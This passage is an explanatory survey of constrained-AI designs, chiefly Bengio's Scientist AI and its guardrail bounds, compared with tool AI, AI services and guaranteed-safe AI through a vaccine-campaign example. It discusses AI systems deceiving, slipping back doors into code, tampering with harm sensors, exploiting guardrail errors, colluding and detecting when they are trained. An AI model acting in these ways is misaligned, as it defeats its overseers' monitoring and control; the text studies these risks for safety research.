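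The Scientist AI proposal traces the danger of present systems to two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can favour deception when deception achieves them. Learning from human text teaches a model to imitate people, including their deception and their efforts to stay alive. Scientist AI would learn to explain what people write without imitating it, and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers.

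### Theories and answers

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and weights each theory by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\, P(D \mid \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a theory and $D$ is the data. The prior, $P(\tau)$, favours short theories by halving with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. $P(D \mid \tau)$ is how probable the theory makes the data. Multiplying the two and scaling the results so they add up to 1 across all theories gives the posterior, $P(\tau \mid D)$.

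The other part, the inference machine, takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$ and estimates how probable the answer is, averaged over all the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, \tau)$$

An ordinary neural network can settle on one explanation when several fit the data equally well, and then be confidently wrong. Scientist AI is supposed to take all of those explanations into account.

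Nobody can add up every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the sum. It can train on cases generated by the world model, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. Bengio and colleagues think this would take much less real data than language models need, because the rules of a world are often far simpler than the skill of answering questions about it, just as the rules of Go are far simpler than the skill of playing it well.

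### Learning from what people say

Most of the available data is text, and much of it is false. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a record that Company X stated on a particular date that its product is safe. A language model learns to produce sentences like the company's. Scientist AI would treat the record as evidence that the company made the statement, and would treat the product's safety and a wish to sell the product as possible causes of the statement. Users could then ask Scientist AI whether the product is safe, instead of what somebody would say about it.

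Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the training in more detail:

1. Software rewrites the sources and marks most sentences as things that somebody said. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to assign probabilities to statements. A second network, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that might account for what the data contain. If a source makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the possibility that the claim is true.
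3. The data stay fixed during training. Developers may not reward, select or discard a version of the Predictor because of what its answers led to in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.
4. In use, a surrounding program asks the Predictor how much harm an answer might do, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

They state what the rewriting software must achieve but not how to build it. The 2025 plan suggested training the networks with GFlowNets, which learn to sample theories in proportion to their probability. Researchers had tried GFlowNets only on short theories in specialised fields.

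Bengio and colleagues expect the system to get safer with more computing power, because its training has only one best solution, the correct posterior. They contrast this with reward-trained systems, which may discover new ways to cheat as they grow. But the posterior is correct only for the given data and prior, so if the data contain no sign of some hazard, more computing power won't reveal it.

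### Three uses

Scientists could use the system to choose experiments. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results provides one bit of information about which is right, while one for which they predict the same result provides none. Scientist AI would look for experiments that distinguish between theories, people would run them, and the results would go into the next dataset. This is a good reply to Gwern's argument that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, because the system can recommend an experiment without performing it. The work would still have to wait for people, though, as it did with Karnofsky's tool.

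Scientist AI could also be a guardrail for an AI agent, which makes it a gatekeeper in the sense used earlier. If the agent proposes to install a software patch, say, the check has three steps:

1. The world model works out the plausible interpretations of the safety rules.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the patch breaks the rules under at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a set limit, the guardrail blocks the patch.

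An ambiguous rule therefore makes the guardrail more cautious, whereas an agent looking for loopholes would pick the most convenient reading. Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing language model as the guardrail in the short term, and later training a full Scientist AI from scratch so that it doesn't inherit a language model's tendency to imitate people.

The remaining use of Scientist AI is research on whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An untrusted agent helping with that research might slip a back door into the code, so Bengio and his coauthors want a trustworthy adviser instead. They add that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. Their proposal therefore postpones powerful agents but doesn't rule them out.

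### A bound on the probability of harm

A guardrail has to evaluate actions without knowing which theory is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the others can outweigh the member who correctly predicts a disaster. If it always adopts the most pessimistic forecast, one member with an implausible theory can block every action. The paper proposes weighing how pessimistic each forecast is against how plausible the theory behind it is.

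Let $H = 1$ mean that harm occurs, $x$ the situation and the proposed action, $D_t$ the first $t$ observations, and $\tau^*$ the true theory. The guardrail picks a cautious theory $\tilde\tau$, the one with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau \mid D_t)\, P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D_t)$$

They prove that after some number of observations $N$,

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D_t) \;\le\; P(H=1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D_t)$$

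The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior probability once there is enough data. Another theory can then have the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm only if it predicts at least as much harm as the true theory.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the theories can be numbered (the list may be infinite), and that no two make identical predictions. It also assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution. The theorem does not specify how large $N$ is.

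An agent that learns as it goes along keeps changing what it observes, so the last assumption usually fails. A second bound does without it, and without $N$. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and everything above it. Call the surviving set $I_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

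$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D_t) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D_t)$$

This works because misleading evidence is rare. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$.

### Three rival theories

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent running a chemical plant proposes raising the temperature, and the guardrail's limit is a 5% chance of an explosion. Theories A, B and C each have a prior of one third. The first batch of data is 14 times as probable under A as under C, and 5 times as probable under B as under C. The posteriors are therefore 14/20, 5/20 and 1/20. A second batch of data has the same probability ratios.

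| Theory | Chance of explosion | Posterior after one batch | Product | Posterior after two batches | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% | 88.3% | 0.09% |
| B | 2% | 25% | 0.50% | 11.3% | 0.23% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 2.00% | 0.45% | 0.18% |

After one batch, the average risk is the sum of the products, 2.57%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. Under the first bound, the guardrail uses C's risk estimate of 40%, because C has the largest product, and blocks the action. After two batches, B has the largest product, so the guardrail uses B's estimate of 2% and allows the action. If C is true, the real risk is 40%. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because two batches may be fewer than $N$.

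With $\alpha = 0.03$, the second bound gives the same decisions, since C's posterior is above 3% after one batch and below it after two. But now the confidence level is known. The condition $\alpha < \delta/3$ requires $\delta$ to be just over 0.09, so the bound holds with a probability of about 91%. For 99%, an operator would need $\alpha$ below 0.0033. C's posterior of 0.45% would then keep it in the set, and it would continue to block the action.

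The second bound also helps with a subtler danger, that an agent might tamper with the instruments that record harm. Under one theory, $H$ means "harm occurred", and under another it means "the instruments recorded harm". The two theories make identical predictions while the instruments work, so no data from that time can separate them. With a small enough $\alpha$, both will very probably stay in the set. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

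### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each payment varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a payment exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. They set the threshold at the average reward of a typical episode's best arm, so pulling an arm that good causes an explosion about half the time. The setup imitates a business in which the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous.

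Each episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and risk limit. They compared the two bounds with a guardrail that uses the average risk and with one that is given the hidden list.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Average risk | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and generally less reward than the cheat |
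| Second bound, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Second bound, middling $\alpha$ | Much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Second bound, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so explosions are frequent |
| First bound | About as cautious as the second with a low $\alpha$, though its assumptions don't hold here |

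Even the cheat did badly at a limit of 10% because risks accumulate. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of exploding, the chance of at least one explosion is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

The results are less encouraging than the theorem. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. When $\alpha$ was large, the bound still held more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger. The guarantee is therefore strong only when $\alpha$ is so small that the agent can hardly do anything. A realistic list would contain vastly more than 1,024 theories, so the true one would probably start with a much smaller prior, and $\alpha$ would have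 to shrink with it.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems. Another is that a real guardrail would only approximate the posteriors, and the agent might learn to exploit the guardrail's errors.

### What it adds to Karnofsky's tool

Scientist AI revives Karnofsky's 2012 proposal that a system should report its findings and leave any action to others, but the two proposals differ in most other respects.

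| | Karnofsky's tool | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches through | Actions, scored by how well they serve the user's aim | Theories, scored by how simply they explain the data |
| What it produces | The best action, with its likely results | The probability of an answer, with supporting statements |
| How it treats uncertainty | One predicted result per action, in the 2011 program | A weighted set of theories |
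| What acts | People | People, or an agent that it monitors |
| What the designers bound | The data and the final step | The training signal, the form of the output and any memory between questions |
| What checks the output | The user | The user, and a second copy that estimates the harm from releasing the answer |
| What people must still trust | That the display is accurate and complete | That training found the right probabilities, and that the data and the definition of harm cover the real dangers |

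Bengio's most important addition is an account of how to get the prediction function, which Tallinn had called a rug with every problem swept under it. Karnofsky specified what the finished program does and assumed that its maker would understand it. Bengio accepts that the predictor will be a neural network and tries to make it trustworthy through its training.

The design also better addresses Yudkowsky's worry that a system would choose explanations for their effect on the reader. Training favours statements that improve the Predictor's own estimates, regardless of how a reader responds to them. But Karnofsky's tool would have produced a plan. A system that only scores answers needs a person or another program to think of good ones, and the 2026 design leaves that creative work to the surrounding program.

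### Whether a predictor can acquire goals

Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency rests on three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals and can do little except give probabilities. They define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that only learns to fit its data has no such preference.

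A commenter in the Less Wrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* objected that a classifier trained to rate chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves", with no change to the model. This is the same argument as Tallinn's master program, and the commenter is right that calling a system non-agentic reveals little about what people can do with it. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results.

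Their more important claim is about the answers themselves. A classifier trained only to rate moves accurately is not rewarded for misjudging one so that a particular side wins. They give two reasons to doubt that training could produce a predictor that distorts its answers to bring about some outcome. First, a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, and ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Second, planning a takeover would use computing capacity that the network needs for accurate predictions.

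The 2026 paper turns this into a bound. Among randomly initialised Predictors that fit the data equally well, let $R$ be the largest share that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper gives no measured values for either. $R$ should be small for harms that need many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging the steps of a takeover harmless. The case for a small $C$ is weaker. Training does not reward harm directly, but a network might develop some form of internal planning because it helps with prediction, and that planning might then serve other ends. Bengio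 and colleagues reply that such planning would have to show up in the network's explanations or cause a consistent pattern of errors, which training penalises. They concede that a network could have beliefs that it never expresses in words.

An honest system without goals can still give dangerous answers. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on Less Wrong, describes a hypothetical user who asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to block this answer, but it can do so only if it classifies building the agent as dangerous.

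### Predictions that change events

Some forecasts help make themselves true, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it. Suppose that announcing a 90% chance of failure would cause enough panic to make the chance 90%, while announcing a 2% chance would keep people calm enough for it to stay at 2%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system trained purely for accuracy could give either, and something other than accuracy must determine which one it gives.

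In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking an AI what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. If a bank would have a 5% chance of failing in that case, 5% is the only correct answer. The approach comes from earlier work on oracles, including *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it. The imagined situation must also be consistent with the data. If its probability is zero, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero and any answer fits, so the guardrail should reject the question.

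The 2026 design lets the Predictor estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. The surrounding program then chooses among the accurate forecasts using explicit rules that people can inspect, which is better than leaving the choice hidden inside a network. The choice is easy for the bank, because nearly everyone prefers the forecast that keeps it open. But if two accurate forecasts of an election would each help a different candidate, there is no obvious neutral rule for choosing between them.

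Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep such choices out of the Predictor. Developers may not even choose between two versions by measuring which made fewer errors after release, though a later training run may use those results as ordinary data. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule, so ordinary commercial development could bring back the pressure that the design removes.

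### A guardrail for other people's agents

The podcast host Robert Wiblin asked Bengio how a predictor without goals would help when the world is demanding and building agents. Bengio conceded that his presentations had focused too much on safe oracles. He said that in the short term, a predictor could improve the monitors companies already use on agents they don't trust. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he had also presented a non-agentic system as a possible first step toward safe agents.

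This accepts the premise of the competition objection, that people will build agents anyway, but not the conclusion that constraint is useless. An automated check is much faster than human review, so a company gives up less by keeping it. Anthropic's decision to let a classifier approve its coding agent's actions suggests that companies will adopt a gatekeeper when it also saves their users trouble.

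The guardrail could be expensive, because Bengio and colleagues want it to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A reckless developer can also leave it out. They say that technical measures alone can't solve this and call for laws and treaties as well. The 2026 safety argument, the strongest theory so far, covers only the Predictor and explicitly excludes the safety of agents built on the Predictor, although there is more demand for those agents.

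### LawZero by late 2026

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that by September 2026 it had also received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

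Funding for Scientist AI came well before the system itself. LawZero's research page lists papers but no trained Scientist AI. The papers include the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview, which describes a neutral estimator that must judge the ideas a generator produces.

The page also lists an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by switching off some activations or adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing labelled examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off activations during training, so a model might be able to detect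 that it is being trained. If so, its good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The experiment supports LawZero's suspicion of present systems but doesn't test the alternative LawZero proposes.

### Tool AI as a policy

While Bengio worked on a technical design, others proposed requiring everyone to build only tool AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, had argued for such limits in an earlier essay, *Close the Gates*. His longer 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should build tool AI and avoid building systems that replace them.

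Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argues that nobody should build such a system until its makers can guarantee that it is secure. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so this rule would allow it. Karnofsky would not have called the car a tool, though, because it carries out its own plans. The rule would also allow Scientist AI, which would be general and intelligent but not autonomous, unless somebody ran it in a loop that made it autonomous.

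He wants hard global limits to keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level, and he thinks this would need less international cooperation than people might expect. Humanity could still decide to exceed those limits, given strong safety guarantees and a global discussion. This answers the competition objection more directly than Karnofsky did in 2012, because if the limits bind every developer, none would fall behind an unconstrained rival. But governments would have to enforce the limits against companies that already make money from general-purpose agents, and measure autonomy in models that a few lines of code can turn into agents.

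## Which objections were answered, and what became of the agent

Anyone who tried to enforce Aguirre's limits would have to decide which systems count as agents, and the designers of constrained AI have never agreed on that. They also disagree about what people should trust in place of an agent's good intentions. Both disagreements are easier to see if every design gets the same job. Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading through a country of ten million people, and the government has to find, test, manufacture, deliver and inject a vaccine.

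### One vaccine, six designs

| Design | What searches | What acts | What the designers bound | What checks | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | One planner | Laboratories, drivers and nurses | The data and the final step | Officials who read the plan | The summary of the plan |
| AI services | Separate services for molecules, trials, factories and routes | People, factory robots and vehicles | Each service's task and resources | Rival services and clients | That the limits hold when the services work together |
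| Drexler's open agency model | Several models that write competing plans | Agents with small tasks, such as booking lorries | Each role's budget and schedule | Critics, monitors and officials | The independence of the critics |
| Open Agency Architecture | A planner inside a model of the epidemic | One policy that runs the campaign, with short-lived helpers | The policy's effects and running time | A model-checker, then a vote | The model of bodies, crowds and supplies |
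| Guaranteed-safe AI | An untrusted AI that designs sequences and delivery schedules | A DNA synthesiser and a delivery controller | Which outputs may take effect | A verifier | The specification and the model |
| Scientist AI | A network that weighs theories about the virus | People, or an agent behind a guardrail | The training signal and the form of the output | A second copy that estimates harm | The probabilities and the definition of harm |

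The table has no row for Critch's boundaries because they only describe what an AI should leave alone. They have to serve as a specification within some other design, as Dalrymple planned.

The choice of AI design matters less than one might expect for the vaccine itself, because scientists can test the molecule on cells, then on animals, then on volunteers, whichever system proposes it. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. For the vaccine, most of the safety comes from the volunteers' test results, and the official's approval adds little.

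The delivery plan is different because it is carried out once and affects everybody. With tool AI, the health minister reads a summary of several thousand steps and has to trust that it includes the important ones. In Drexler's open agency, the minister sees rival plans and critics' objections to each, which helps unless the critics all miss the same problem. In Dalrymple's architecture, a proof covers every step, but it holds only if people travel, mix and keep appointments as the model predicts.

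Stopping the campaign is not always safe either. If the delivery controller shuts down at a deadline, vaccine warms up in the lorries and people miss their second dose. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about the controller of a moving car, which is one reason they want a backup system. In a campaign planned with tool AI, the lorry drivers are already a backup.

### The injection

In every design, someone eventually has to inject a vaccine into someone else. A strict rule against crossing people's boundaries would forbid that injection as well as an attack. Critch's account of consent permits the injection if the patient's own decision-making leads to it, which covers an adult who walks into a clinic. It gives less guidance about a two-year-old whose parents decide, or a worker who will lose a job by refusing. Someone who refuses may also pass the virus on, which would cross other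 people's boundaries.

Where people give the injections, as with tool AI, consent is between nurse and patient, and medical law already covers it. The danger arises earlier, when people are persuaded to attend. A minister who asks for the plan that vaccinates the most people may get one that relies on frightening them. A service that writes leaflets, or an agent with that task in an open agency, could also frighten people if its score rises with attendance. So whichever component writes the invitation has to be trustworthy.

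In the formal designs, somebody has to write consent into the specification. Take the sample specification from Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI, under which the chance that the AI harms anyone who would otherwise have escaped harm must be below 1 in 10,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vaccine would save 20,000 lives and that one injection in a million causes a severe reaction. If all ten million people have it, about ten will react badly, and the chance that at least one does is

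$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 0.99995$$

So the campaign fails; it would pass only if the risk from each injection were below about 1 in 100 billion. Confirming that in a trial would take about 300 billion volunteers, more people than have ever lived, without a reaction in any of them.

One repair is to compare total harm with and without the vaccine. The campaign then passes easily, but it would also pass if soldiers held people down to vaccinate them. A better repair is to exclude harm from any risk the patient knowingly accepted. Whether the vaccine passes then depends on consent, so the world model has to represent whether each patient understood the risk and felt free to refuse. Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI is unsuitable for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, which now include this one.

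Scientist AI's guardrail has the same problem. Any plausible theory predicts that someone among ten million people will react badly, so a guardrail that limits the probability of harm to anyone would block the campaign, however good the theories are. Whoever defines harm for the guardrail has to decide whether an accepted risk counts as harm.

### Where the objections went

Critics raised seven main objections to these designs. In the table below, "answered" means the designer removed the reason for the objection. "Moved" means the objection now applies to the component named, and "inherited" means it applies about as strongly as before. The guaranteed-safe AI column includes Dalrymple's architecture and Safeguarded AI.

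| Objection | Tool AI | AI services | Open agency model | Guaranteed-safe AI | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by advice | Moved to the summary | Moved to the adviser's scoring rule | Moved to the critics | Moved to the AI that helps write the model | Answered in theory |
| Plans too complex to check | Inherited | Moved to rival services | Moved to the critics | Answered, relative to the model | Moved to the estimate of harm |
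| Easy conversion into an agent | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited | Moved to hardware that demands proofs | Inherited |
| Competition | Inherited | Inherited | Moved to the pace of human review | Moved to agreements between rivals | Moved to laws and treaties |
| Collusion or emergent agency | Inherited | Moved to the diversity of the services | Moved to the independence of the critics | Answered for proofs, moved to the modellers | Moved to the training |
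| Incomplete specification | Moved to the user | Moved to clients and models of approval | Moved to the people who choose | Inherited | Moved to the definition of harm |
| Wrong world model | Inherited | Moved to testing | Moved to the monitors | Inherited | Moved to the list of theories |

The clearest success is that a proof can verify a plan too complex for anyone to follow. The world model may be much easier to understand than the plan tested against it, as the rules of Go are easier to understand than expert play. If it isn't, the proof only moves the difficulty to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that which of these is true in a given field is an empirical question. The model is probably easier to understand for the software in a vaccine refrigerator. This is much less clear for an epidemic, where a good model of people's behaviour could be harder to understand than the vaccine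 delivery plan.

Scientist AI's entry for manipulation is easier to dispute, because nobody has trained the system. Yudkowsky's worry came from the reward for influencing readers, which the design removes more thoroughly than any earlier proposal did. But the surrounding program still has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, such as how many people will come to the clinics.

No design has resolved the competition objection. Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents would add little value, but this has not held up in the market. His later model gives up little ability, but it still has to wait for people to choose. That wait can do harm even without a commercial rival. In an epidemic where infections double every week, two weeks of deliberation mean starting the campaign with four times as many cases.

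Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and conclude that only global coordination can end the race to build it. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on rules if a safer system already provides many of the benefits. They make a reasonable argument that such a system could make a treaty more attractive, but the treaty would still have to constrain developers, as would any agreements that guaranteed-safe AI might make easier to verify.

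Drexler persuaded Dalrymple that capable systems need not collude, but only for large groups of carefully designed systems. Dalrymple agreed with Yudkowsky that the probability of collusion between just two AI systems in an unrestricted contest approaches 1 as they become more capable.

Even a group full of conflict may act as a single agent. Drexler used the difficulty of combining members' preferences as a reason not to treat a group of AI systems as one agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that difficulty, but argue that a group can be an agent in its own right because its attitudes don't reduce to those of its members. States, for example, still go to war when their political parties disagree. Drexler claimed only that a group need not become one agent, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes rivalry among AI services weaker evidence of safety than he suggested.

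Two objections to guaranteed-safe AI predate it. In 2012 Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that someone would prove an AI design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of safety. Dai said this often happens in cryptography, even after decades of practice. Karnofsky added that the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that appears only after the AI has substantially changed its surroundings. He was arguing against the Singularity Institute's plan for an agent with provably good goals, but the argument applies almost unchanged to a verifier.

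Machine-checked proofs have since addressed much of the worry about mistakes in the proof, but the definition of safety and the model could still be wrong. Credal sets and monitoring reduce the danger from a wrong model, and narrow tasks make a specification easier to complete. These changes justify calling guaranteed-safe AI safer than the plan Karnofsky criticised, but the risk sum in the section on guaranteed-safe AI shows why the objections still stand.

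To address incomplete specifications, Drexler instead proposed training a model on news, history, fiction, law, philosophy and advice columns to predict what people would approve of, then holding public challenges to find its mistakes. Such a model would very likely predict that people object to forced injections, even without a rule about them. But it would be a learned predictor with no proved limit on its errors. Designers can therefore choose a specification that covers more or one they can prove things about, but nobody yet knows how to get both for a problem as broad as a vaccination campaign.

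Tallinn's objection has been the hardest to remove. His master program, a short loop that carries out an AI's output, works on a tool, a service, a planner in an open agency or a Scientist AI. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking chips are the only technical measure among these proposals that would stop someone with a copy of the AI from misusing it, and they depend on every chipmaker's cooperation.

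### What "agent" came to mean

Part of the disagreement about agents is over what the word means. For example, people might disagree about whether a program is an agent if it decides which lorry takes vaccine to which clinic and then sends the drivers their orders.

In 2012, Karnofsky would have called the system an agent because it carries out the action it scores highest. If a clerk had to press a button before the orders went out, he would have called it a tool. He assumed that an agent powerful enough to matter would be extremely dangerous, and that programmers could avoid building one.

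In 2019, Drexler would have called a coding agent a service and seen no harm in also calling it an agent. His report treats agents as one of many kinds of product that AI development can supply. He traced the idea of the utility-maximising agent to an idealised model of human decision-makers, and thought that people who applied it to every intelligent machine were treating machines as human without noticing. He wanted to avoid a single general agent that keeps transforming itself. So today's coding agents are something Karnofsky wanted to avoid, but Drexler may not have.

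In 2022, Critch turned to the question of how to protect things that make decisions, which in the vaccine example are the patients rather than the program. He avoided the word "agent" and spoke of living systems. Yudkowsky had mentioned a related difficulty in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which was how an AI would find "the user" inside its own model of the universe. Critch's work bears on this difficulty because one proposal is for the AI to look for a boundary.

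In Drexler's open agency model of 2023, an agent is something that fills a role. The dispatch program has a task, a budget and a deadline, and the same underlying model might write the national plan and later criticise a rival plan. "Agency" now meant the organisation, including its people, rather than a property of the machine.

Dalrymple treated the agent as an optimiser that nobody has to trust. Dalrymple and colleagues use "agent" for whatever their verifier checks, including a "bioengineering agent" and a "climate agent" that designs ways to stabilise the climate. They also describe an agent that interacts only with a theorem-prover and can only add proved statements to a library. Karnofsky would have had to call this system an agent because it acts, but they expect it to have no meaningful influence on the real world. In their approach, how dangerous a system is depends on what it can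 affect and what someone has proved about it, so calling it an agent no longer reveals much about the danger.

By 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, affordances and goals. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. They warn that an AI sealed inside a computer still has some affordances, because it can influence its operators. The dispatch program has a goal and a fleet of lorries but little general intelligence, so they would probably not consider it a serious danger. Scientist AI is supposed to have the intelligence without the goals. Karnofsky's tool was not meant to be an agent either, but he removed the instruction to act, whereas Bengio and colleagues try to train a system that has no preference about what happens.

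Both approaches assume that a builder can tell from a system's construction whether it is an agent. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts its behavior. On a strong version of this view, nobody could certify that a system is not an agent before watching it behave. One commenter, writing after GPT-3, compared agency to a security hole, which can turn up in any interesting system without anyone having put it there.

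This doubt counts most against designs whose safety depends on leaving the agent out. It counts less against guaranteed-safe AI, because a proof about a system's effects holds within the world model whether or not the system contains an agent. Dennett's view is too strong as a general rule, since engineers who train a system to pursue a reward have reason to expect goal-directed behaviour in advance. His argument is stronger for systems trained without such a reward, because the absence of a reward is weaker evidence against goals than its presence is for them.

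### How much of this is one lineage

The designs fit neatly into a story in which each author repairs the last one's mistake. The documents support only part of that story.

The best-documented line of influence runs through Dalrymple. He took the name and many of the ideas of his architecture from Drexler, and both were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when Dalrymple published it. He also wrote that he was optimistic about a short list of prohibitions largely because of Critch and Garrabrant's recent progress in formalising boundaries. In the acknowledgements of the 2024 paper, Dalrymple thanks Drexler for describing safe AI as separate parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the meeting at Bletchley Park there as a key cause of the paper. Safeguarded AI came directly from Dalrymple.

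The Bletchley meeting also suggests that the proposals did not develop in a single line, because people who discover that their plans are similar have usually developed them separately. Dalrymple and colleagues say their paper identifies a "convergence between several existing approaches". Several of the approaches they list come from researchers in formal verification and automated reasoning, such as Sanjit Seshia, Jeannette Wing and Christian Szegedy. They do not claim that the three components are new, and trace them to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. They cite Drexler's open agency article but do not cite his 2019 report, Critch's posts on boundaries or Karnofsky's essay.

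There is less evidence of a link between Karnofsky and Drexler. Both wanted the benefits of general AI without a general agent, and both took part in the same small debate. Drexler developed his report as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He wrote that he had made little effort to credit ideas properly, and that many very likely had antecedents he hadn't cited. Karnofsky's tool AI may be one of those antecedents, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. Yudkowsky's list of unexplained parts could equally have led Drexler to separate planning from advising, but there is no record of that either.

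Scientist AI resembles tool AI, but the predecessor that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is the AI oracle. They compare their design with the oracles that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied in 2012 and that Armstrong and O'Rorke studied later. Karnofsky had taken care to distinguish his tool from those oracles. Bengio's part in the 2024 paper connects him to Dalrymple, but he had already published a plan for a cautious scientist AI that February, and the paper cites it.

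Bengio and colleagues also list four ways to make an agent less dangerous, each of which resembles an earlier design, at least loosely. Engineers can restrict what the agent is able to do, as the oracle's keepers would, make it plan over a short period, as Dalrymple's deadlines do, or have another AI check its actions, as a gatekeeper does. They can also narrow its knowledge, but this is less like Drexler's services than it sounds, because he wanted even a translation service to know a great deal about the world. Bengio and colleagues present these as options open to any engineer, and people facing the same problem may well find them independently.

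Describing these proposals as a single lineage also hides how much the first and last differ. Karnofsky proposed tool AI as an alternative to building an AGI and relying on an argument that it was safe. He rejected Omohundro's account of AI as a goal-seeker, and Omohundro later co-wrote two of the main papers on proving AI safe. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore owes at least as much to the side Karnofsky was arguing against in 2012 as to tool AI.
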